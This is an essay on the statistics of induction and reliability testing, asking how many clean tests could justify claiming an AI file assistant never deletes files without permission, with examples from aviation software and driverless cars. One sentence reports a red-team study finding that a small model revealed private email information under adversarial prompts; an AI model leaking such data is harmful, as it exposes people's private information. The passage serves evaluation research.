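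Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, uses a rule that corrects the inductive method itself as evidence comes in, so that an endless run of uniform cases has a probability above zero. A simple example shows how faster learning can achieve this. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of a failure just after *k* clean tasks is 1/(*k* + 2). These chances shrink so slowly that an endless clean run has probability zero. If the chance were 1/(*k* + 2)² instead, that probability would be exactly one half. Reserving half of the probability for "never fails" at the start and spreading the other half evenly over all failure rates gives the same figures. In this example at least, learning faster from a clean record is equivalent to giving "never fails" a positive probability from the start.

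### Which rivals the tests can rule out

Suppose the company gives "never" a prior probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over all failure rates. An assistant that never fails is certain to pass 10,000 tests. If the failure rate could be anything, Laplace's calculation puts the chance of passing at 1 in 10,001. The posterior probability of "never" is therefore

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/10,001) = 99.9%

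After 10,000 successful tests, Laplace's rule gave the assistant a 0.1% chance of completing 10 million tasks without a failure. With the same test results, that chance rises to at least 99.9% solely because the company assigned a 10% probability beforehand to the claim that the assistant never fails.

That result depends on comparing the universal claim mostly with alternatives that are easy to rule out. An even spread puts 99% of the alternatives' probability on failure rates above one in 100, and only 0.01% on rates below one in 10,000. But a company that has trained its assistant not to delete files has little reason to expect it to do so on half its tasks. The more plausible alternative is that the assistant fails rarely, and the tests are much worse at ruling that out.

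| Failure rate if "never" is false | Chance of 10,000 clean tests | "Never" rises from 1% to | "Never" rises from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, spread evenly | 0.01% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| One in 10,000 | 37% | 2.7% | 23% |
| Anything from one in a billion to 1, with each power of ten equally likely | 53% | 1.9% | 17% |
| One in a million | 99% | 1.01% | 10.1% |

If the alternative to the universal claim is the even spread of failure rates, the company's final probability is nearly the same whether it starts at 1% or 10%. The tests barely change the company's starting probability if the alternative is a failure rate of one in a million. It would then need about 5 million clean tests to get from 10% to 95%.

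The third row is perhaps the most realistic, because it allows for a very low failure rate without assuming a single figure. In that row, the probability of "never" reaches only 17%, but the probability that the next 10 million tasks are all clean is 48%. Under some of the remaining rival hypotheses, the model fails so rarely that customers would probably never see a deletion.

Bayesians, who treat learning as updating prior probabilities, often say that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. The last row of the table shows how long that can take. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, makes the more basic objection that no prior is harmless. If the cases are independent beforehand, "all" must start at or near zero, which Norton considers dogmatically sceptical. If "all" starts above zero, a long enough unbroken run must make a person nearly certain that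 the next million cases will fit it too. The same is true of any generalisation that fits the cases and starts above zero, including that all radium chloride is in Paris. Norton considers this kind of prior unreasonably credulous, and quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's remark that such rapid learning tempts one to speak of "jumping to conclusions".

A Bayesian can answer that the run of good cases may have to be extremely long. If a generalisation has a prior probability of one in a trillion, and the rest is spread evenly over its rivals, it needs about a trillion clean cases to reach 50%. Chemists could give the Paris hypothesis a prior that low because they know that people can carry crystals abroad. But they didn't learn this from the probability calculus, and Norton argues that the inference depends mostly on such outside knowledge.

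### What one crystal can show

Norton's main example is a generalisation that chemists accepted from very few cases. Marie Curie carried out several thousand crystallisations to separate tiny amounts of radium chloride from barium chloride. In her 1903 dissertation, she reported that crystals of the two salts look exactly alike. Ernest Rutherford repeated this as a general fact in 1913, although hardly any radium chloride existed.

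The number of crystals chemists have examined can't explain their confidence in generalizing from one grain to the rest. A chemist who finds that one grain of table salt is a perfect cube would not conclude that every grain is, and salt can even form octahedra if urea is present. The property that carries over is the *crystallographic system*, which chemists and mineralogists took generations to find. It classifies crystals by their axes, and crystals in the same system can have many different outward shapes.

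Around 1800, René Just Haüy developed a theory that crystals are made of tiny units, whose shape is the same throughout a given substance. If that were right, one good sample would be enough to deduce a substance's crystal form. But some substances have more than one form, as carbon does in graphite and diamond. Chemists could still rely on the weaker principle that each substance *generally* has one characteristic form, which makes the inference from one sample strong but not certain.

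Curie's wording also protected her against the main risk, which was that radium chloride might have a second crystal form. Radium is chemically so similar to barium that barium chloride would then probably have a matching form, and her claim that the two chlorides' crystals are alike would still be true.

Norton concludes that "All induction is local." An induction is good because of facts about its subject, and no universal rule can replace them. Doubts about an induction then become questions for research, such as whether a salt has a second crystal form.

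Haüy's principle is itself a generalisation, however, so Hume's challenge applies to it too. Norton answers that a true background fact makes an inference good whether or not anyone knows the fact, but people must know it before they can know that the inference is good. The problem of justification remains, but the principle still helps chemists because it draws on what they know about many other substances. If 95% of salts have a single form, one crystal of a new salt makes it about 95% probable that all its crystals share that form, provided that the new salt is typical. Norton thinks that restating the inference in this way adds only an illusion of precision. But a company that must decide whether to release a product could use a similar base rate to set its prior for a universal claim.

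### What the fact would be for a trained model

Developers already know one fact of this kind. Every copy of a model version has the same *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine the probability of each token. A test of one copy is therefore evidence about how every customer's copy will handle the same task, as long as the harness and settings are the same. In the same way, a chemist's test of one crystal is evidence about other crystals of the same salt.

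The company also has to generalise from one task to another, and it has no equivalent of Haüy's principle for doing so. Innocent rewording can greatly change a model's replies, so two requests that look alike to a tester may differ in ways that affect the reply. This is evidence against any simple principle for generalising across tasks.

As with crystals, much depends on classifying the cases the right way. A tester might sort tasks by type of file and find no deletions among spreadsheets, photographs or program code. But some of the real failures came from a file named "~" or from a session that ran too long, and tests sorted by file type could miss both. A thousand short sessions without a deletion support a claim about short sessions. To extend that claim to long sessions, the company needs some further fact, such as a known mechanism that prevents deletions whatever the task.

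The histories of earlier models might also support a universal claim. Suppose that 20 previous versions of the assistant had passed the same 10,000 tests, and that each had then completed 10 million tasks without an unauthorised deletion. If we apply Laplace's rule to versions instead of tasks, the probability that the next version to pass will do equally well is 21/22, or about 95%. The company would reach that figure with 10,000 new tests instead of 190 million. This relies on the new version being like the old ones, which is doubtful if the company has changed the training method or given the assistant new tools. If the company had kept records of earlier changes of that kind, it could check whether they had led to deletions.

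## How probable must the claim be before we rely on it?

With a good record from 20 earlier versions, the company could be about 95% sure of its claim about the next one. Whether 95% is enough depends on what people will do with the claim and what they will lose if it is false. A customer who backs up every file might accept much less, but a photographer who keeps the only copies of a client's wedding pictures on the same computer should want more.

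The breadth of a claim and the harm a mistake could do are separate reasons for caution. A broader claim is less probable on the same evidence. Greater potential harm doesn't change how probable the claim is, but it raises the probability we should require before relying on it. An exception to "The assistant never writes dates in the American style" would hardly matter, even though the claim covers every task. But nobody should rely on "The assistant will not delete the hospital's only copy of its patient records tonight" without very good evidence, although it covers only one task.

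### Weighing the gain against the loss

People can be more or less confident in a claim, but they often have to act on it completely or not at all. Jeffrey (1956) points out in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that a skater who is fairly sure the ice will hold can't put only part of their weight on it. The *acceptance threshold* is how probable a claim must be before it is right to rely on it for a given purpose.

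Suppose that relying on a claim brings a gain of *B* if the claim is true and a loss of *C* if it is false, both compared with not relying on it. If the claim has probability *p*, the expected gain is *pB* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. Relying on the claim is worthwhile on average when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If the photographer would save $100 worth of time by letting the assistant work unsupervised, but would lose $99,900 if the pictures disappeared, *C* is 999 times *B* and the threshold is 99.9%. A customer with backups who would save the same amount, but lose only $25 worth of time restoring the files, has a threshold of 20%.

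Expressed as odds, the threshold is *C* to *B* in favor of the claim, so the photographer needs odds of at least 999 to 1. The table shows how many clean tests are needed to reach various thresholds if "never" starts with a probability of 10% and the only alternative is a failure rate of one in a million.

| Loss as a multiple of the gain | Acceptance threshold | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
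| 1 | 50% | 2.2 million |
| 19 | 95% | 5.1 million |
| 99 | 99% | 6.8 million |
| 999 | 99.9% | 9.1 million |
| 999,999 | 99.9999% | 16 million |

Each tenfold increase in the loss adds only about 2.3 million tests. But if the alternative were a failure rate of one in 10 million, every figure in the last column would be ten times as large. A broader claim has to exclude rarer failures, so broadening the claim can add far more tests than increasing the loss does.

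These figures assume that the grader works. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that it can't recognise deletions at all, so every test looks clean whatever the assistant does. Then clean tests alone can raise the probability of "never" from 10% to at most about 99.1%. That is below the photographer's threshold, so someone must also check the grader to reach it.

The loss *C* also has to be an average over the ways the claim could be false. If the assistant fails once in a billion tasks, "never" is strictly false, but a customer who relies on it will almost certainly lose nothing. Most customers need only the narrower claim that the assistant won't delete anything during their own tasks. By Laplace's rule, after 10,000 clean tests, the probability that the next 1,000 tasks will all be clean is about 91%. That is enough for the customer with backups, but the photographer would need about a million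 clean tests.

### Who should set the threshold?

Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists must set thresholds of this kind too. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how morally serious a mistake would be. We should want better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had even asked themselves the question in that form. Statisticians usually accepted a 5%, 1% or 0.3% risk of error, but Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about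 these figures.

Rudner argued that scientists must judge whether evidence is strong enough even if they only report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide whether to act on it. A scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and must have judged the evidence for that second hypothesis strong enough.

Jeffrey defended the reply anyway. In his example, scientists test a sample of polio vaccine and find no active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that the whole batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If the scientists simply accept or reject the hypothesis that the batch is safe, they may serve one of the two badly. Applying the strictest standard anyone could need would deny the vet a vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientists instead report a probability,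 the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

Jeffrey answered Rudner that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that this position had serious difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis, and it doesn't look much like actual science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

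When a company announces that its assistant never deletes files, it makes the same decision for the photographer and the customer with backups. Under Jeffrey's proposal, it would publish a probability instead. But a company that initially gave the claim a 10% probability could end up anywhere from 10.1% to 99.9% after the same 10,000 tests without a failure, depending on which failure rates it considered plausible. Customers who saw only the final figure would not know what the company had assumed about those rates. The company could publish the test results and let customers work out their own probabilities, but few customers would know how.

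Even the test results can depend on value judgements. Philosophers use Carl Hempel's term *inductive risk* for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Hempel held that values can't change how well supported a hypothesis is, but that people need them to decide how much risk of error to accept. Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists take such risks well before they accept or reject anything, when they choose their methods, classify what they observe and interpret the results.

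Douglas's main example is a study of dioxin in rats that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 and that regulators relied on heavily. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In the 1990 review, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists disagreed so much that they decided by majority vote. Their verdicts led Maine to relax its regulations. Treating every borderline growth as harmless could leave the public exposed to a poison, while treating them all as cancer could impose needless costs on industry. Concealing the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because they could recognise the rats on higher doses from other damage to the liver. The lowest dose also required a judgement, because it had no detectable effect but the study, with only 50 rats in each group,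 could not have detected a 1% increase in cancer.

Graders of AI models face borderline cases too. Suppose that in four of the 10,000 tests, the assistant overwrote an old draft that the user probably no longer wanted. The company has a zero-failure record only if the grader decides that these were not deletions. The company should report the four cases separately, as Jeffrey could answer, but it can't do this for every small choice it makes in designing and grading 10,000 tests. Douglas is therefore right that some value judgements will remain in the evidence. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele reaches a similar conclusion about scientists who advise policy makers, but grants that critics had good reason to fault Rudner's original argument.

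### Two paradoxes about being nearly sure

Even if everyone agreed on a threshold of 99.9%, people wouldn't necessarily be entitled to assert every claim that reached it. In *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, the philosopher Martin Smith considers a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.99% chance of losing, so a person who accepts any claim above the threshold can accept, for each ticket, that it has lost. Together, these claims imply that every ticket has lost, but the person knows that one has won.

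This is the *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Raising the threshold doesn't remove the paradox, because it recurs with a larger lottery. Smith gives the example of tossing a fair coin 100 times. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of heads and tails, and each is almost certain not to occur, yet one of them will.

Kyburg's solution was to deny that a person who is justified in believing several things is always justified in believing what follows from them together. Smith prefers to keep that principle and deny that the odds alone can justify believing that a ticket has lost.

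The *preface paradox*, which David Makinson published in 1965, leads to a similar conclusion without a guaranteed winner. An author has carefully checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book must contain some mistakes. If the book makes 300 statements, the author is 99% sure of each, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are true is only about 5%. It seems reasonable for the author to believe each statement and also that at least one is false.

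A claim about 10 million tasks combines 10 million claims about single tasks. If Kyburg is right, the company can't establish "never" by accepting each of these claims separately. It has to show that they are probable enough when taken together. If the tasks are independent, a 99.9% chance of no deletions requires the chance of a deletion on each task to be no more than about one in 10 billion.

### Is a clean test record like a lottery ticket?

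Most philosophers agree that the holder of a losing lottery ticket doesn't know that it has lost before hearing the result, however long the odds were. In Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be*, a computer's owner sets it to choose its background colour at random, with a one-in-a-million chance of red and blue otherwise, then turns it on and leaves the room. Bruce, who knows nothing about this, walks in and sees a blue screen. Bruce is more likely to be wrong about the colour than the owner, because people misperceive colours more often than once in a million times. But Bruce can say that the screen is blue, whereas the owner should say only that it almost certainly is.

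Smith explains the difference by asking what would have happened if each of them were wrong. If Bruce seems to see blue and the screen is red, there must be some explanation, such as a hallucination or a coloured light. But if the random number happens to be the one for red, no further explanation is needed. Smith says that evidence gives *normic support* to a claim if the claim is true in the most normal circumstances in which the evidence is true. Bruce's evidence gives this support, but the owner's doesn't, because red would be as normal an outcome as any other.

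Other philosophers have proposed different conditions for knowledge. Duncan Pritchard defends a *safety* condition, on which a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. On a *sensitivity* condition, a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it had been false. In another of Smith's examples, Bob knows that he has lost a lottery with 100 tickets after hearing the winning number on television, but doesn't know that he has lost one with a million tickets whose result he hasn't heard. Sensitivity explains the difference, because if Bob had won the small lottery, he would have heard his own number. Smith replies that this can't be the whole explanation, since Bob would have had just as good a reason to throw away a winning ticket if the announcer had hallucinated and read out the wrong number.

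The company's belief that the assistant never deletes files without permission is not sensitive to rare failures. If the assistant did so once in a million tasks, the company would almost certainly still have a clean record and hold the same belief. The belief is more sensitive to frequent failures, because an assistant that failed once in 100 tasks would almost certainly have failed some of the tests. The case also differs from a lottery with a guaranteed winner, since the assistant may really never delete a file without permission. The company can therefore believe "never" without contradicting anything it knows.

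Smith's distinction is harder to apply to the assistant. John Hawthorne had argued that our grounds for believing a healthy person won't soon have a fatal heart attack are statistical, like our grounds for believing a lottery ticket will lose. If those grounds are too weak for the lottery, many of our ordinary beliefs may be unjustified too. Smith answers that a healthy person's sudden death would need an explanation, whereas a winning ticket would not. Some of the assistant's possible failures resemble the heart attack. If it deleted a folder because shortening a long session had removed the user's instructions, an engineer could find the cause. Others resemble the lottery, because software that draws tokens at random will occasionally draw a destructive one.

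Smith's requirement seems too strict for random failures. Suppose the company ran 50 million tests and all were clean. If the failure rate were one in a million, the chance of this would be about 2 in 10²². But a lucky run of any length needs no special explanation, so on Smith's view the company still could not believe outright that the rate was below one in a million. It could believe that this was overwhelmingly probable, as Smith allows a ticket holder to know that the ticket has very probably lost. In practice, a customer would lose nothing if the company worded its announcement that way.

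### The probabilists' reply

McGlynn, in *Justification as ‘Would-Be’ Knowledge*, argues against Smith and defends the traditional view that a belief is justified when the evidence makes it probable enough, even in lottery cases. Probability can also explain some of the facts that Smith uses against this view. If the holder of ticket 5472 in a 10,000-ticket lottery overhears a stranger say that it won, the holder should believe it. Smith takes the ease of this change of mind as a sign that the odds had never justified believing that the ticket had lost. But if strangers report the winning number correctly 99% of the time, and are equally likely to name any other ticket by mistake, a stranger would name 5472 only about once in a million times if it had lost. The report therefore outweighs the odds of 9,999 to 1 against the ticket and should make the holder 99% sure that it won.

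Roush, in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, uses probability to explain why courts are reluctant to convict on *bare statistical evidence*, which shows only how common something is in a group. In one example, a camera records 24 of 25 prisoners attacking a guard, but nobody can tell which prisoner stood aside, so each is 96% likely to be guilty. Roush assigns a value of 1 to convicting a guilty prisoner and −1 to freeing one, and a value of −20 to convicting an innocent prisoner and 0 to freeing one. Compared with freeing the prisoner, convicting therefore gains 2 if he is guilty and loses 20 if he is innocent, which makes the acceptance threshold 20/22, or about 91%. By this calculation, the court should convict all 25, although one of them is certainly innocent.

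David Papineau thinks courts should allow such convictions. Roush objects that a court following this rule would convict an innocent prisoner every time one came to trial. On this account, the rule is flawed because it is based only on how probable guilt is, and not also on how often the test would find an innocent person guilty.

Roush measures the quality of evidence by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference to how probable the claim is. Suppose one in 1,000 of a factory's widgets is defective. One inspector approves every widget without looking. Another doesn't know how common defects are, so she starts out 50% sure that each widget is sound, but she has a detector that is right 99.9% of the time for both good and defective widgets. Both inspectors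 can be 99.9% sure that a widget they approve is sound, but the likelihood ratio is 1 for the first inspector's approval and 999 for the second's. If a batch of 10,000 happened to contain 5,000 defective widgets, the first inspector would make 5,000 mistakes and the second about ten.

A company that approved each new version of its assistant without testing it, because earlier versions had done well, would be like the first inspector. Testing is better, but it mainly helps rule out common failures. The likelihood ratio from 10,000 clean tests is about 22,000 against a failure rate of one in 1,000, but only 1.01 against a rate of one in a million, where those tests are hardly better than no testing.

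The company might answer that it only wants to be right, so what matters is a high probability, wherever it comes from. This is a fair answer for a single decision when the base rate applies. But Roush points out that adopting a rule has consequences of its own. If courts convicted on base rates alone, prosecutors who had a base rate to cite would have no incentive to look for better evidence. Developers with a good record would likewise have less reason to test their next model.

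### Does knowledge depend on the stakes?

Some philosophers think that whether people count as knowing something depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, surveys their arguments. In an example from Keith DeRose, Thelma, Louise and Lena stop by their office to settle a bet about whether their colleague John is at work. They see his hat on his door and hear someone mention checking a letter with him. Thelma collects her winnings and says that she and Lena both know John was there. Police investigating a crime then ask Louise whether John was there, and she says that neither she nor Lena knows. All three women have the same evidence. Contextualists argue that Thelma and Louise can both be right about Lena, because "know" sets a higher standard in a conversation with the police than in one about a bet.

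Subject-sensitive invariantism, a form of *pragmatic encroachment*, instead makes the standard depend on the knower's own situation. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath describe two travellers at a station in Boston. Jeremy, who is going on holiday, asks a man whether the train makes all the small stops, and the man says it does. Matt, who urgently needs to reach one of those stops, overhears. Jeremy can board the train without checking further, but Matt ought to check. If people may act on whatever they know, then Matt doesn't know that the train will stop there, although Jeremy does. Similarly, the customer with backups might know that the assistant won't delete their files, while the photographer, who has read the same test report, does not.

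Anyone who thinks that people can know a claim without being certain of it faces the difficult question of how probable the claim must be. Pragmatic encroachment offers an answer. Fantl and McGrath hold that a claim is probable enough when the remaining doubt doesn't stand in the way of acting on it. In a simple choice between relying on a claim and not relying on it, the lowest probability that meets this condition would be the acceptance threshold.

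But the acceptance threshold changes for reasons that seem unrelated to knowledge. If checking becomes more expensive, a person gains more by relying on a claim unchecked, and the threshold falls. That makes sense when deciding whether to rely on a claim, but critics find it odd that Matt could come to know where the train stops because the ticket office started charging for information. Jessica Brown gives the example of a surgeon who has studied a patient's chart and knows which kidney to remove, but should still look again before operating. If she is right, people can know something and still need to check it again before acting on it. Williamson suggests that Matt does know where the train stops, but doesn't know that he knows. Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, adds that philosophers have said surprisingly little about what stakes are, and distinguishes the stakes of an event,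 of knowledge and of an action.

The photographer needs the claim to be 99.9% probable before relying on the assistant, whichever of these theories is right. The theories differ on whether a photographer who is only 95% sure could still know that the claim is true.

Neither theory settles what the company may announce to the public. The photographer and the customer with backups will read the same sentence in different contexts and with different amounts to lose, which is Jeffrey's vaccine problem again. Nado's view that professionals owe more careful checks than knowledge requires applies to the company whatever its customers have at stake, but it doesn't provide a number either. The company could publish its evidence and say which losses it considered when it judged that evidence good enough. For example, if it disclosed that it had assumed customers keep backups, the photographer would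 learn that the claim was not meant for someone with only one copy of the pictures.

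## What does a test record with no failures show?

A company that publishes its evidence instead of claiming that its assistant "never" fails can use its 10,000 clean tests to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit is the highest rate at which passing every test would not take surprising luck.

### The rule of three

The probability of *n* clean tests, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, shrinks as the failure rate *p* grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability is down to 5%:

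(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.03%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than a few dozen tests the limit is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*. A failure rate of 0.03% would mean about 3,000 unauthorised deletions in 10 million tasks. The company's record is just about compatible with that rate, and also with a rate of zero.

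The 95% is a confidence level, not the probability that the rate is below 0.03%. The two figures agree for someone who initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, as Laplace did, but someone with good reason to suspect a rate of 0.1% should be less sure that the rate is below 0.03%. The limit also assumes that the tests are independent and representative of customers' tasks, and that the grader catches every deletion.

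A failure during testing raises the upper limit, but the limit can still be calculated. Clopper and Pearson's exact method, published in 1934, works for any number of failures. One failure in 10,000 tests gives an upper limit of 0.047%, and two give 0.063%. The method can also set a lower limit. Chaudhary and colleagues apply it to language models, using prompts drawn independently from a stated distribution. They found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when the prompts were adversarial.

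### What stronger claims cost

The same formula shows how many clean tests the company would need for a stronger claim about the 10 million tasks.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 deletions expected | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Fewer than 10 deletions expected | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| Fewer than one deletion expected | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
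| At least a 95% chance of no deletions | 1 in 195 million | 580 million |

The last figure, 580 million tests, is about three times the 190 million that Laplace's rule required, because it combines two safety margins. The company would be 95% confident that the chance of completing 10 million tasks without a failure is at least 95%. Under Laplace's assumption, 580 million tests without a failure would put that chance at 98%.

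Suppose each test costs ten cents to run and grade. The company spent $1,000 on its 10,000 tests, and would spend $3 million on 30 million tests or $58 million on 580 million. A large developer could afford this, but a good product might still fail the test. An assistant that makes one unauthorised deletion in 30 million tasks has a third of the failure rate allowed by the claim of fewer than one expected deletion, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 30 million tests without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about one in 285 million.

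### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a target for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This target is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

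Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer starts out knowing nothing about a system's reliability and sees it run for *t* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another *t* hours without one is one half. This is Laplace's rule applied to hours instead of tasks. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion, which would take about 114,000 years. Someone who needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must have most of that confidence before testing begins.

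In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

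Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If it kept falling at the same pace, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so those that remain cause failures less and less often. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a worse fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except another long run without failures.

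Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli (1991) show in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the versions may be much less reliable together if their failures aren't independent. For a program that runs once a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million with independent failures, but could be as high as 1% without them. Testers can establish that joint failures are rare enough only by running the same long tests they hoped to avoid. An input that makes one version fail is also likely to be hard for the others. A company that adds a second model to check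 the assistant's commands has the same problem, since both models may misread the same odd folder name.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a program receives one input a day in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so it gains nothing from this. The file assistant is closer to the exception, because the company can run thousands of copies at once and so test tasks far faster than any customer assigns them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test set-up and the program that judges the results then matter more than the number of tests. They also say that the limit on what testing can show depends on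 the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, and that their earlier work is commonly misread as setting a fixed numerical limit.

Regulators have certified aircraft without such proof. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly, although *design for validation* quotes the authority's head of avionics as admitting that it could not fully verify that software.

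### How far must a driverless car drive?

American drivers are involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe. At 95% confidence, the rule of three gives 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. At the 50% confidence level that carmakers sometimes use for components, about 64 million miles would be enough. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

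Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in five US areas by the end of June 2026. They had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance on similar roads. The taxis had no such crashes in three of the five areas, but those three records provide very different amounts of evidence of safety.

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at that rate | 95% upper limit for Waymo, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
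|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.004% | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The Atlanta figures alone don't rule out that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, but the Los Angeles record shows that they are much safer in that city. An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found them safer, with 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that people would typically report to the police. Waymo counts every crash, whoever was at fault, so its record probably looks worse than its driving. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the more serious crashes and found that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers.

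Deaths are rarer, and Waymo doesn't report them separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would be enough only if there had been no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles. On a safety engineers' mailing list, Derek Jones called this "just silly" and asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, so its cars drove about 50 million miles in the next three months. At that pace they would need a little over 40 years to drive 8.8 billion miles and less than a year and a half for 275 million. But the cars were carrying paying passengers on those miles. Lorenzo Strigini replied to Jones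 that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before mass operation, and a large fleet supplies the evidence only once mass operation has begun.

Chambers (2025), replying to Strigini in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that changing one line of code or one neural network parameter invalidates any claim based on earlier safe operation. Waymo's figures pool miles from many software versions, because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. Taken literally, Chambers's rule would discard good evidence, since most changes leave most of a system's behaviour unchanged. But fixes sometimes fail. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 US regulators began to examine whether a Waymo software update had stopped its cars from driving past stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for the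 update being fully in place. Waymo reported no collisions.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

All these calculations assume the tester knows only the test results. Strigini thinks this is unrealistic, because developers take many precautions before putting a car on the road, and those precautions are a reason for some confidence. But a full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could defend such a detailed prior.

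In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Strigini, Littlewood and others have developed, the assessor states only the part of the prior they can justify, such as a 50% probability that the assistant never deletes files without permission. The assessor then uses whichever complete prior consistent with that part gives the least reassuring answer.

Suppose the assessor gives "never" a prior probability of *θ*. In the worst case, the remaining probability all sits on a single failure rate, *q*. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the next *m* tasks will be clean is then

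[*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

and the assessor picks the *q* that makes this smallest. A high *q* does little damage, because an assistant that failed often would probably have failed the tests. A very low *q* does little damage either, because the assistant would probably get through the 10 million tasks as well. The worst value lies in between. With a 50% prior and 50 million clean tests, it is about one failure in 42 million tasks. An assistant with that rate has a 30% chance of passing the tests and then a 21% chance of deleting something in use.

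| Prior probability of "never" | Clean tests needed to be at least 95% sure of 10 million clean tasks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 210 million |
| 50% | 50 million |
| 90% | 3.2 million |

A justified 50% prior therefore removes the need for hundreds of millions of the 580 million tests that the rule of three requires. With the company's 10,000 tests, the same prior guarantees a probability barely above 50%. If an assessor gives "never" a prior probability of zero, no number of tests provides a guarantee, because all the probability could be on a failure rate high enough to cause trouble in use. A model that samples its words almost always has some minute chance of failing, so the assessor should attach the prior to a failure rate too low to matter, such as one in 10 billion, rather than to "never". This changes the table very little.

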